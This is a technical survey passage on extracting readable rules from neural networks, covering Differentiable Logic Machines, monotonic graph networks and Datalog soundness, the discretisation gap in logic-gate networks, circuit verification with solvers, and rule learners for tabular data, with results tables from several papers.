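This design weights individual predicates, whereas ∂ILP weights combinations of whole rules. With 64 predicates to choose from, a unit needs 128 weights, compared with 2,016 if every possible pair had its own weight.

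Extraction keeps the predicate with the largest weight in each softmax, replaces the fuzzy operators with ordinary ones and traces back from the output to find the units it depends on. This works only if one predicate dominates each softmax, and Zimmer and colleagues warn that a network can solve a task perfectly with its weights still spread out. They therefore lower the softmax's temperature during training, which concentrates the weight on the predicate with the highest score. With raw scores of 1 and 0, for example, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.88 and 0.12. They also add random noise to the scores and randomly drop parts of the network, reducing both as training goes on.

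With all these techniques, 95% of training runs on the family and graph tasks produced extracted rules that passed every test, compared with 58% with a plain softmax. Zimmer and colleagues do not report how often the network and its extracted program agree, but the two must agree on any test where both score 100%.

On the ten family and graph tasks, the best Differentiable Logic Machines matched the perfect scores of neural logic machines. They also trained more reliably on the hardest tasks, succeeding in 70% of runs on the maternal great-uncle task. They needed more memory during training but much less after it, because the extracted program computes only the predicates it uses. The table gives the figures for the grandparent task.

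| | Neural logic machine | Differentiable Logic Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,357 seconds, 70 MB | 1,629 seconds, 382 MB |
| Testing with 100 people | 17 seconds, 6,093 MB | 10 seconds, 1,002 MB |
| Testing with 130 people | out of memory | 19 seconds, 2,161 MB |

### A program that checks for the wrong parent

The extracted program for grandparents is correct. After Zimmer and colleagues removed its repetitions, three short rules remained, which say that someone's grandparent is a person whose child has that someone as a child. The program for `hasFather` is more revealing. As printed in an appendix, it has nine rules, and they simplify as follows:

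```
F = X has a father in the data
M = X has a mother in the data

hasFather(X)  =  ((F and M) or (F or M)) and M
              =  (F or M) and M
              =  M
```

The program actually checks whether X has a mother. This mistake did not affect its accuracy, presumably because everyone in the randomly generated family trees has either both parents or neither. The program may well match the network exactly, since the network did not need to tell the two parents apart to fit the training data. The program would fail on a family tree that records only one of someone's parents. More tests from the same generator would never expose the fault, but simplifying the nine rules would.

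Some programs are harder to check. The one for `uncle` has 14 rules, 13 of which define invented predicates with names such as `Pred9`. One rule, as printed, requires the same fact to be both true and false.

### Harder tasks without readable policies

Zimmer and colleagues' basic method could not learn a readable program for path finding or the full blocks world by reinforcement learning. When they let the weights stay spread out, the network did about as well as a neural logic machine.

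They trace the difficulty to the training schedule, which starts with few objects and adds more as the network improves. If the softmaxes settle on definite choices early, the program suits only small problems and is hard to train further. If they settle late, the network has already learned a solution that depends on mixtures of predicates, which is hard to turn into a program.

Stacking several machines, each able to use the rules extracted from the one before, helped with path finding but not with the blocks world. The stack produced a readable blocks-world program only when it learned to imitate a teacher that could already solve the task, and this took four machines of eight layers each.

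Even a readable program may not determine what the system does. For a simpler block-stacking task, Zimmer and colleagues extracted this rule:

```
move(X,Y) ← (onGoal(X,Y) or floor(Y)), not on(X,Y), top(X)
```

The rule allows moving a block from the top of a stack either to its goal position or to the floor. Several moves usually qualify, and a separate component picks one at random. The rule therefore describes which moves the system treats as good, but not which one it will make.

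### Monotonic graph networks

Graph neural networks are the family with the clearest formal results. Each entity in a knowledge graph has a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. A layer updates each channel by combining the entity's own numbers with those of its neighbours:

```
new value = f( bias + weights × own values
               + for each relation: weights × sum of neighbours' values )
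```

Here f is a function that never decreases as its input grows. In the last layer, a channel stands for a predicate, and the network predicts a fact if the channel's value reaches a threshold.

Ordinary Datalog has no "not", so adding facts cannot remove a conclusion. A network with the same property is called monotonic. A network is monotonic if all its weights are zero or positive, because new facts can then only raise its values or leave them unchanged.

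Monotonicity is why a few small tests can prove a rule sound, as in the earlier example of predicting `link(a,b)` from `edge(a,b)` alone. Without it, some other fact in a larger graph might cancel the prediction, and no finite list of examples would be enough.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) goes further and proves that every network in a broad monotonic class has a faithful program. If the network takes the largest value among the neighbours, ordinary Datalog is enough. If it can also sum values, the rules may need inequalities to count neighbours, as they did for DRUM. The program matches the network when its rules are applied once. The paper shows that the program can be computed from the network, but leaves practical extraction to later work.

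Monotonic networks cannot learn exceptions. For example, they cannot learn whether a point has exactly one outgoing edge, because a point loses that property when it gains a second edge. A neural logic machine can learn this property.

### No sound rules at 99.66% accuracy

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, examined a popular graph network, known as R-GCN, that allows negative weights. A small made-up network shows why negative weights matter. Suppose it predicts that X is at risk of flu if this score is at least 1:

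```
score(X) = (number of X's contacts with flu)
           − (number of X's vaccinated contacts)
```

The rule "anyone with an infected contact is at risk" is unsound, because one vaccinated contact can cancel the infected one. Requiring five infected contacts does not help, because five vaccinated ones would cancel those. No Datalog rule for this prediction is sound, because a Datalog rule can require facts to be present but not absent, and enough extra vaccinated contacts will always cancel the infected ones it requires.

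Morris and colleagues call such a channel unbounded. To find unbounded channels in a trained network, they try random combinations of properties and relations and look for one that lowers the channel's value further with every entity added. Finding one such combination proves that no Datalog rule for the channel's predicate is sound.

They trained two-layer networks on standard benchmarks and on graphs they had extended with known rules. In a "hierarchy" graph, for instance, one relation always implies another, and the network has to predict some of the implied facts. A "super-hierarchy" graph contains many more of these implied facts, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. For comparison, they trained a second version of each network, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step.

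| Graph and type of rule | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no negative weights | Known rules that are sound, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

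In the standard networks, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset, so no Datalog rule could be sound, including the known ones. Removing negative weights made many of the known rules sound and usually raised accuracy, because it ruled out patterns that these graphs do not contain.

The bottom row shows that high accuracy does not guarantee sound rules in a monotonic network either. Nearly half the known rules were unsound, meaning that their conditions alone were not always enough for the network to predict the conclusion. The network must often have relied on other facts in the graph to lift the score above the threshold.

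The proof about standard networks covers all possible graphs, and its counterexamples may need more extra neighbours than any real graph contains. A rule could therefore still match the network on almost all realistic data. Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. The stricter result matters when someone else can add to the graph. For example, if a network flags suspicious accounts, a fraudster might be able to hide one by linking it to enough harmless ones.

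The result also depends on how the network combines information from a node's neighbours. The original R-GCN can scale each sum by a number that depends on the graph, such as the number of neighbours, while Morris and colleagues fix this number at 1.

### Accuracy traded for sound rules

Because real data often contain exceptions, Morris and colleagues also built graphs that mix ordinary rules with rules such as "R implies T, unless S holds". They trained intermediate versions of the network too, repeatedly setting the smallest weights to zero until adding facts could no longer lower the values of a chosen share of the output channels. The table gives the results for WordNet with hierarchy rules of both kinds. The third column covers only the rules without exceptions, because Datalog cannot express the others.

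| Channels that must not fall | Accuracy | Known rules that are sound | Sound rules found with two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement (standard) | 89.0% | 0% | 0 |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 513 |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 947 |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 3,589 |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% | 3,042 |

The first step lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points without making any of the known rules sound. Removing all negative weights made about half of them sound but lowered accuracy by 22 points in total.

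When a rule has an exception, a monotonic network either ignores the exception and makes false predictions, or misses facts that the rule implies. On a second mixed dataset, the network without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were true. Morris and colleagues conclude that it had learned the rules without their exceptions. Rules extracted from such a network can be false about the data even when they are sound for the network.

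The trade-off did not appear in the same form on the standard benchmarks. When Morris and colleagues removed negative weights, accuracy on NELL-995 rose from 60.4% to 91.9%, but a measure that does not depend on a threshold fell slightly, from 0.080 to 0.074. They explain that few validation examples were useful for choosing a threshold, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the monotonic network was better.

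The number of sound rules is also a poor measure of how much of the network's behavior they explain. On one Freebase benchmark, the network without negative weights had 13,640 sound rules with a single condition, but 69% of its output channels gave the same value whatever the input. If that value is above the threshold, the network always predicts the corresponding predicate, so every rule that concludes it is trivially sound. Morris and colleagues count sound rules but do not report what share of the network's predictions those rules derive. An auditor would need that share to judge whether the rules are complete.

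### Averages and scoring functions

Two papers from 2025 extend this work to other designs. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* covers networks in which each node averages its neighbours' values instead of adding them. Non-negative weights do not make these networks monotonic. For example, if X's only contact has flu, the average is 1, but adding a second, healthy contact lowers it to 0.5.

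Correspondingly, the paper reports almost no sound rules on two standard benchmarks and on the WordNet symmetry data, where all the known rules had been sound for Morris and colleagues' monotonic networks. On one Freebase benchmark, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions, so they predicted the rules' conclusions regardless of the facts. The paper calls these rules absurd but notes that the networks did learn them, and that extraction is useful because it exposes them.

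*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* removes a different limitation. The method that Morris and colleagues used can predict a link between two entities only if some fact already connects them. Many practical systems instead compute a list of numbers for each entity and use a scoring function to judge any pair. A common type of scoring function multiplies the two lists and a third list for the relation, position by position, and adds up the results:

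```
score of R(a,b) = a1·r1·b1 + a2·r2·b2 + …
```

If none of these numbers can be negative, raising an entity's values cannot lower the score. The paper proves that combining a monotonic network with such a function keeps the whole model monotonic, so the same small tests can establish whether a rule is sound. Both the network and the scoring function must then avoid negative numbers, so neither can use a fact as evidence against a link.

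## What does a logic-gate network lose when its gates are fixed?

Fixing the gates of a logic-gate network usually lowers its accuracy only slightly. In one set of tests on eight image datasets, accuracy on unseen images fell by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and some newer training methods avoid most or all of this loss. Each neuron in these networks learns a logical operation, such as AND, and the finished circuit is normally the deployed model, so its gates describe exactly what runs. That description is hard to follow for the most accurate image circuits, which have tens of millions of gates.

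### Sixteen gates for each neuron

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design. Each neuron receives two values from the previous layer, through connections that are chosen at random before training and stay fixed. Training determines only which logic gate the neuron applies to those values. Two true-or-false inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate assigns true or false to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true), gates that pass on one input unchanged, and gates that are always true or always false.

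Gradient descent needs gates that also accept values between 0 and 1. AND becomes A·B and OR becomes A + B − A·B, as in Differentiable Logic Machines, and the other gates follow the same pattern. For example:

```
A xor B       A + B − 2·A·B
A implies B   1 − A + A·B
```

A softmax turns each neuron's 16 raw scores into weights, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of the 16 gates' outputs. The last layer's neurons are divided equally among the classes, so with 1,000 neurons and ten classes, each class has 100. The network adds up the outputs in each group and predicts the class with the highest total.

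To deploy the network, Petersen and colleagues keep only the gate with the largest weight in each neuron. All values are then 0 or 1, and the class totals are counts of votes. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes later designs that also learn the wiring and the thresholds that turn continuous inputs into bits.

Different weights can describe the same relaxed neuron. Compare these two:

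```
0.50·AND + 0.48·OR + 0.02·A    =  0.50·A + 0.48·B + 0.02·A·B
0.50·A   + 0.48·B  + 0.02·AND  =  0.50·A + 0.48·B + 0.02·A·B
```

Before discretisation, the two neurons give identical outputs for every input, but discretisation turns the first into an AND gate and the second into a gate that passes on A. On inputs of 1 and 0, both relaxed neurons output 0.50, but after discretisation the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Discretisation therefore depends partly on details of the weights that have no effect on the relaxed network. This does most harm when a neuron's relaxed output is close to 0.5, as it is here.

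### Many small changes in one direction

Discretisation can also introduce errors when every neuron has nearly all its weight on one gate. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 0.95 on AND and 0.05 on OR. The two gates agree when both inputs are equal, but on inputs of 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the neuron outputs 0.05. After discretisation it is an AND gate and outputs 0.

Suppose class A has 100 such neurons, each with inputs of 1 and 0. Class B also has 100 neurons. Three of them output exactly 1 and the rest output 0.

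| | Total for class A | Total for class B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed network | 5 | 3 | A |
| Circuit | 0 | 3 | B |

Each neuron's output changed by at most 0.05, but all 100 changes went in the same direction, so the prediction changed. If half the outputs had risen and half had fallen, the changes would have cancelled out.

The weights contain enough information to get this right. Drawing each of the 100 gates at random, with a 95% chance of AND and a 5% chance of OR, would give class A five votes on average, and class A would beat class B about 74% of the time. Keeping only the largest weight for each gate gives class A no votes.

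### The size of the gap

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues reported that accuracy drops by less than 0.1%, because most neurons settle on a single gate. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured the drop on eight datasets, using networks with six layers of 64,000 neurons. The table shows five of these datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

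| Dataset | Relaxed network, test accuracy | Circuit, test accuracy | Discretisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.17 points |
| EMNIST (letters) | 91.43% | 91.04% | 0.38 points |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.37% | 90.00% | 0.36 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.31 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.86% | 23.10% | 0.76 points |

As with GLIDR, the gap gives only a minimum for disagreement: the circuit and the relaxed network disagreed on at least 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Both scored 100% on the training images, so a fidelity score computed on those images would have shown no disagreement.

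Yousefi and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 12 layers on CIFAR-10, with 256,000 neurons per layer, and found that the gap was larger and took longer to close in deeper networks. In the 12-layer network, 49.81% of the neurons, mostly in the early layers, had weights about as spread out as those of an untrained neuron. Yousefi and colleagues call these neurons "unused", but each one still becomes a gate in the circuit, and the choice of gate is close to arbitrary.

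### Choosing definite gates during training

Their remedy makes each neuron commit to one gate while training is still going on. On every pass, the system adds random numbers, known as Gumbel noise, to the neuron's 16 scores and uses the gate with the highest result. This selects each gate with a probability equal to its softmax weight, so the neuron in the example would act as AND on 95% of passes and as OR on the other 5%. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so the system borrows one from the weighted average, a trick called the straight-through estimator:

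```
output used in the forward pass   =  output of the chosen gate
gradient used to adjust weights   =  gradient of the weighted average
```

Yousefi and colleagues report that this reduced the gap by 98% and the share of unused gates to zero. Training also reached the ordinary network's best circuit accuracy 4.5 times faster. Each network trained for about 48 hours on a graphics processor, and the ordinary network was still improving when time ran out. Longer training might therefore have reduced its gap too, so some of the difference may reflect faster training.

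They attribute the improvement to the noise. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

```
loss without noise  +  π² / (12·τ²) × curvature of the loss
```

where τ is the softmax temperature. Training with noise should therefore favour solutions where the loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights, including those made by discretisation, do less damage.

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, disputes this explanation. Kim first divides the discretisation gap into two parts:

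```
selection gap    =  accuracy in training mode
                    − accuracy with one relaxed gate per neuron
computation gap  =  accuracy with one relaxed gate per neuron
                    − accuracy with one true-or-false gate per neuron
```

The selection gap comes from replacing the average of 16 gates with one of them. The computation gap comes from rounding the inputs to bits. If two pixels each have a brightness of 0.6, relaxed AND gives 0.36, while a circuit that first rounds both pixels to 1 gives 1. The computation gap disappears if the inputs are already bits during training.

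Kim then trained six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST images, with and without noise, and with either a weighted average or a single gate in the forward pass. The table gives the selection gap at temperature 2.0, the highest in the experiment.

| Forward pass during training | Gumbel noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | no | 24 points | 0.6 points |
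| Weighted average | yes | 40 points | 2.1 points |
| Single gate | no | 0 | 0 |
| Single gate | yes | 1.1 points | 0.0 points |

Noise made the gap worse when the network used a weighted average. Using a single gate without noise removed the gap, because the network then computes the same thing in training as the final circuit does. In the voting example, such a network would predict B during training, and the mistake would raise the loss while the weights could still change.

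The gaps of 24 and 40 points occurred partway through training and had mostly closed by the end. At a temperature of 1, as in the original design, the weighted average without noise never had a gap above 0.1 points. Kim's results therefore show that using a single gate in the forward pass is enough to eliminate the selection gap, but on this small task there was barely a gap to eliminate at ordinary settings. They are weaker evidence that noise never helps. In Yousefi and colleagues' comparison, on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers, noise alone seemed to reduce the gap, and adding the single-gate forward pass reduced it further.

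In Kim's MNIST experiment, combining noise with single gates caused accuracy to fall to about 51% at a temperature of 0.05, because the training signal kept reinforcing whichever gate the noise selected. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the neurons' confidence increases. With CAGE, accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 98% at every temperature.

Other recent designs use the straight-through estimator for the wiring as well as the gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes a network that chooses the connection with the largest weight in the forward pass. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that discretising a network after this kind of training creates no gap.

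### A zero gap and a poor circuit

A circuit can match its relaxed network and still be a poor circuit. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, separates the two questions:

```
discretisation gap  =  circuit's loss − relaxed network's loss
optimality gap      =  circuit's loss − loss of the best possible circuit
```

Gerlach proves that confident neurons do not guarantee a small optimality gap, even if the relaxed network is as good as it can be. The proof resembles the voting example. Suppose the ideal total for some output is 5 and N neurons contribute to it. Each neuron puts a weight of 5/N on "always true" and the rest on "always false", so the relaxed total is exactly 5. With 100 neurons, each puts 95% of its weight on "always false", and with 10,000 neurons, each puts 99.95% there. Keeping only the gate with the largest weight makes every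 neuron "always false" in both cases, which gives a total of 0. The increase in loss stays the same however confident the neurons become, although making any five neurons "always true" and the rest "always false" would give a perfect circuit.

This rules out any general guarantee based on confidence alone. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a network, so Gerlach also examined trained networks on CIFAR-10. The experiment fixed one neuron at a time to its largest-weight gate and recorded how much the loss changed. How concentrated the neuron's weights were turned out to be a poor guide, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and the type of network. A simple estimate worked much better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99:

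```
estimated change in loss  =  average over examples of
    (slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output
     × change in the neuron's output)
```

Gerlach then tried using the same estimate to choose a better gate for each neuron, but this often increased the loss. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable only for small steps. Switching to the largest-weight gate typically changed a neuron's output by about 0.002, whereas switching to the gate with the best estimate changed it by about 0.65.

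The last experiment compared six ways of fixing the gates, using two network designs in two sizes. The table gives the test accuracy of the finished circuits.

| When the gates become definite | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, after training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
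| One by one, when the estimate predicts a lower loss | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| One by one, when a neuron's weights settle | 64.1% | 68.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| Layer by layer, when a layer's weights settle | 64.1% | 67.7% | 60.6% | 71.4% |
| Throughout training, with CAGE | 63.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

No method was best on all four networks. The simple method of fixing every gate partway through training beat waiting until the end on every network, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. CAGE, which targets the selection gap directly, gave the least accurate circuit on Compact-S. For deployment, circuit accuracy is therefore a better basis for comparing methods than the size of the gap, since a method can shrink the gap by making the relaxed network worse.

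### Image accuracy and gate counts

The original networks did well on digits but poorly on photographs. Random wiring mostly combines pixels from unrelated parts of an image, while edges and textures depend on neighbouring pixels. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, replaced much of the random wiring with small trees of gates that each look at one patch of the image. A tree with four inputs computes

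```
gate3( gate1(a1, a2), gate2(a3, a4) )
```

The network applies the same tree at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner also works in another. An OR over neighbouring results then records whether the pattern appeared anywhere nearby.

Making the networks deeper also required changing their initial weights. A neuron that spreads its weight evenly over all 16 gates outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, because half the gates output 1 for any combination of inputs. Little information about the image therefore gets through several layers of nearly untrained neurons. The 2024 networks start with about 90% of each neuron's weight on the gate that passes on its first input, so information reaches the last layer from the start of training. Without this initialization, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.99% to 76.18% in one of the larger networks.

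| Network | Dataset | Gates | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, small | MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| Original, largest | MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Convolutional, small | MNIST | 147,000 | 98.46% |
| Convolutional, largest | MNIST | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| Original, small | CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| Original, largest | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, smallest | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 million | 60.38% |
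| Convolutional, medium | CIFAR-10 | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| Convolutional, second largest | CIFAR-10 | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| Convolutional, largest | CIFAR-10 | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest convolutional network came within two points of the largest original network's accuracy with less than a tenth of the gates. But the last 1.3 points of accuracy took another 32 million gates.

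The 2026 studies of discretisation used smaller networks and scored well below 86%. Kim reached about 58% on CIFAR-10 with 768,000 gates, and Gerlach's best circuit reached 71.4%. Scaling up is still difficult. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that extra depth harms accuracy even with better starting weights, and attributes this to the use of 16 separate weights per neuron. It proposes an alternative that needs only a quarter as many.

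### Checking a circuit with a solver

A finished circuit is a logical formula, so a computer can check some of its properties for every possible input. The usual tool is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. To check a circuit, the solver searches for an input that violates the desired property.

A made-up circuit approves payments using three inputs: whether the customer's identity has been confirmed, whether the amount is small and whether a manager has agreed.

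```
gate1   = confirmed AND small
gate2   = confirmed AND manager
approve = gate1 OR gate2
```

To prove that the circuit never approves a payment without a confirmed identity, the auditor uses the solver to search for an input that makes `approve` true and `confirmed` false. If `confirmed` is false, both AND gates output false, and so does the OR gate. The solver determines that no such input exists, which proves the rule. If `gate1` had been an OR gate, the solver would have returned a small, unconfirmed payment as a counterexample.

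In larger circuits, each gate becomes a few short conditions. For a gate c that computes a AND b, they are

```
(a or not c)    (b or not c)    (c or not a or not b)
```

The number of conditions grows in proportion to the number of gates. Vote counting can be encoded in the same formula, because adders and comparisons are also circuits. The search can still take far too long, because Wurm's hardness result also covers simple Boolean networks.

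The proof applies only to the circuit. If `gate1` came from a neuron in the relaxed network with weights of 0.95 on AND and 0.05 on OR, that neuron would output 0.05 for a small, unconfirmed payment. With enough neurons like this, the votes could add up to an approval, as they did for class A.

A solver also needs the property it checks to be written in terms of the inputs. It could check that changing any single input bit of a particular photograph never changes its label, but not that the circuit never mistakes a cat for a dog, because nobody has a formula for which sets of pixels show a cat.

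The direct evidence that this kind of checking works comes from TTNet, a related method that Benamira and colleagues presented in 2023. TTNet trains a convolutional network whose neurons output only 0 or 1, lists each neuron's outputs in a truth table, and converts the tables into logic gates. Petersen and colleagues write that the resulting circuits allow "efficient and effective formal verification". Their own method learns the gates directly and produces circuits with a different structure, which might be easier or harder for a solver to check.

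### Claims of speed and claims of interpretability

Most researchers who develop these networks want speed and don't promise that people will be able to read the result. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues emphasised that a single processor core could classify more than a million MNIST images per second. In their 2024 paper, they emphasised chip area and speed, including a circuit that classifies a CIFAR-10 image in 24 nanoseconds with 80.17% accuracy. Yousefi and colleagues also present efficiency as the goal, as does Gerlach. Kim mentions interpretability as one reason for using definite gates, but Kim's experiments measure accuracy, training speed and the selection gap.

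The claims of interpretability come mainly from researchers who convert other models into circuits. Brudermueller and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary neural network on medical data, translated it into random forests (large collections of decision trees), and then converted those into AND and NOT gates. They argued that doctors could check and understand small circuits of this kind. Benamira and colleagues put both "interpretable" and "verifiable" in the title of their paper on TTNet. Yet TTNet needed 189 million gates to reach 70.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 60 times as many as the convolutional logic-gate network that reached 71.01%.

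Small circuits are more realistic for a person to read. On three standard logic puzzles called the MONK's problems, the 2022 networks used between 72 and 144 gates, few enough for a patient reader to trace, and scored 100%, 90.9% and 97.7%. The rule and decision-tree learners in the same comparison scored only about 70% on the second puzzle. For predicting income from census data, the network had 1,280 gates and was right 84.8% of the time, and logistic regression was equally accurate with 234 parameters.

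At 50 gates to a page, the smallest MNIST circuit in the table above would fill 960 pages, and the largest CIFAR-10 circuit would fill 1.2 million. Automatic simplification can remove gates that only pass on a value, but rewriting the remaining gates as if-then rules can make the description even longer. The individual gates also have no obvious meaning. In a randomly wired network, a gate in the first layer might test whether one pixel near the top of the image is bright and another near the bottom is dark, and the next layer combines the result with that of another equally arbitrary test.

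## How do rule networks for tabular data compare with other classifiers?

Most rule networks for tabular data are clearly less accurate than gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. FLARE, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) presented in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, comes closest. In their own tests, it came within about one point (out of 100) of boosted trees on one collection of datasets but fell further behind on another. FLARE reaches this accuracy by adding up scores from many rules, each of which can be partly true. Users can see all the rules, but each prediction depends on several of them together.

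Rule networks suit tabular data because the columns have names. Readers can understand a condition such as "income below 20,000", but usually not a gate that combines two pixels.

### Discrete rules that run from the start

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented RRL, the Rule-based Representation Learner. Its first layer turns numbers into yes-or-no conditions by comparing them with bounds, such as "income above 18,400". RRL picks the bounds at random before training and keeps them fixed, but it learns which ones to use. The next layers combine the conditions into rules with "and" and "or". The final layer gives each rule a weight for every class, then scores each class by adding up the weights of the rules that hold.

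RRL can join groups of alternatives with "and", which keeps some rules short. For example, a rule that requires at least one condition from each of ten pairs lists 20 conditions. The same rule would list 10,240 if it had to be written as an "or" of "and" combinations.

Each logical layer has two versions that share their weights. The continuous version uses weights between 0 and 1, and the discrete version rounds them to 0 or 1. In its basic form, the continuous "and" is

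```
and  =  product over all conditions of ( 1 − w·(1 − h) )
```

where h is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A condition with a weight of 0 has no effect.

Suppose a rule for refusing loans has a weight of 0.6 on "income below 20,000" and 0.4 on "payment overdue". If weights are rounded at 0.5, the discrete rule checks only income, so it refuses an applicant who has a low income but no overdue payment. Suppose this applicant should have been approved. Raising the second weight from 0.40 to 0.41 would not change the discrete rule's output, so gradient descent would have a gradient of zero. The same change would lower the continuous rule's output from 0.60 to 0.59, giving gradient descent a nonzero gradient to use.

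RRL's training method, gradient grafting, combines the two:

```
gradient for a weight  =  slope of the loss at the discrete output
                          × slope of the continuous output
                            with respect to the weight
```

In the example, the discrete rule wrongly refuses the applicant, so the output should fall. In the continuous version, a larger weight on "payment overdue" would lower the output, so training raises that weight. Once it passes 0.5, the discrete rule requires both conditions and stops refusing this applicant.

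The loss is always computed on the discrete version, which is also the version used after training, so there is no discretisation gap. The same is true of logic-gate networks that use a single gate in the forward pass. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the weakness of an earlier 2020 method, in which the rules extracted from a large network could behave so differently from it that they became useless.

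Large rules cause another problem, because a product of many numbers below one quickly approaches zero. If 200 conditions each contribute a factor of 0.95, the product is about 0.000035 and its gradient almost vanishes. RRL passes the product v through 1/(1 − log v), which raises this value to about 0.089. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) argues that this does not fully solve the problem and that grafting makes training more complex.

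DR-Net, from 2021, also runs discrete rules during training but uses the straight-through estimator. NeuRules, from 2026, learns an ordered list of rules, including the thresholds in their conditions. It trains a smooth version of the list and gradually turns it into discrete rules.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested these learners with each other's training methods. The table gives their average macro-F1 on 42 datasets with default settings. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

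| Learner | Straight-through | Grafting | Smooth training, discrete rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 31.10 | 66.84 (own method) | 58.80 |
| DR-Net | 57.98 (own method) | 63.21 | 41.26 |
| NeuRules | 59.55 | 62.90 | 63.96 (own method) |

With the straight-through estimator, RRL mostly predicted a single class, which supports the claim in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), a later paper on RRL, that this estimator does not suit RRL. Training a smooth model and extracting the rules afterwards lowered RRL's score by 8 points and DR-Net's by almost 17, but it worked well for NeuRules.

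### Soft training followed by pruning and rounding

Neural DNF networks leave the conversion into discrete rules until after training. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of several "and" combinations, so the network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes. Inputs range from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

```
output  =  tanh( sum of w·x  +  δ·(largest |w| − sum of all |w|) )
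```

A node's output counts as true when it is positive. The node acts as "and" when δ is 1 and as "or" when δ is −1. If a node has two weights of 6, one true input and one false input, the inputs cancel out, leaving an output of −6 (false) for an "and" node and 6 (true) for an "or" node. Training starts with δ close to zero and gradually increases its magnitude, because the network may otherwise fail to learn any rules.

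Cingillioglu and Russo introduced these networks in 2021, and a 2023 version handled several classes. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) adapted them for agents that act step by step. Its experiments use games instead of tables, but they show where the conversion loses accuracy.

The conversion starts by pruning connections, removing one only if the agent then behaves the same way or, for an agent that acts partly at random, if no action's probability moves by more than 0.001 from its original value. Thresholding then changes every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6 and makes each node's output definitely true or false. When an agent needs to act partly at random, thresholding applies only to the "and" layer. After another round of pruning, each node becomes a rule.

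Pruning is designed so that it barely reduces performance. Writing down the rules doesn't reduce it at all when both layers are discrete, because Baugh and colleagues prove that the program and the thresholded network give the same answer for every true-or-false input. They attribute the drop in performance to thresholding.

In blackjack, the networks won 42.17% of games before the conversion and 40.79% after it. The share of situations in which they preferred a different move from a reference strategy rose from about a fifth to 27.9%, so the networks and their extracted programs must have disagreed in at least 7% of situations. In a taxi game, the converted networks got stuck from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions. Baugh and colleagues describe a drop in performance here too, but their table gives the programs a slightly higher average score than the original networks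 when both sample actions according to their probabilities.

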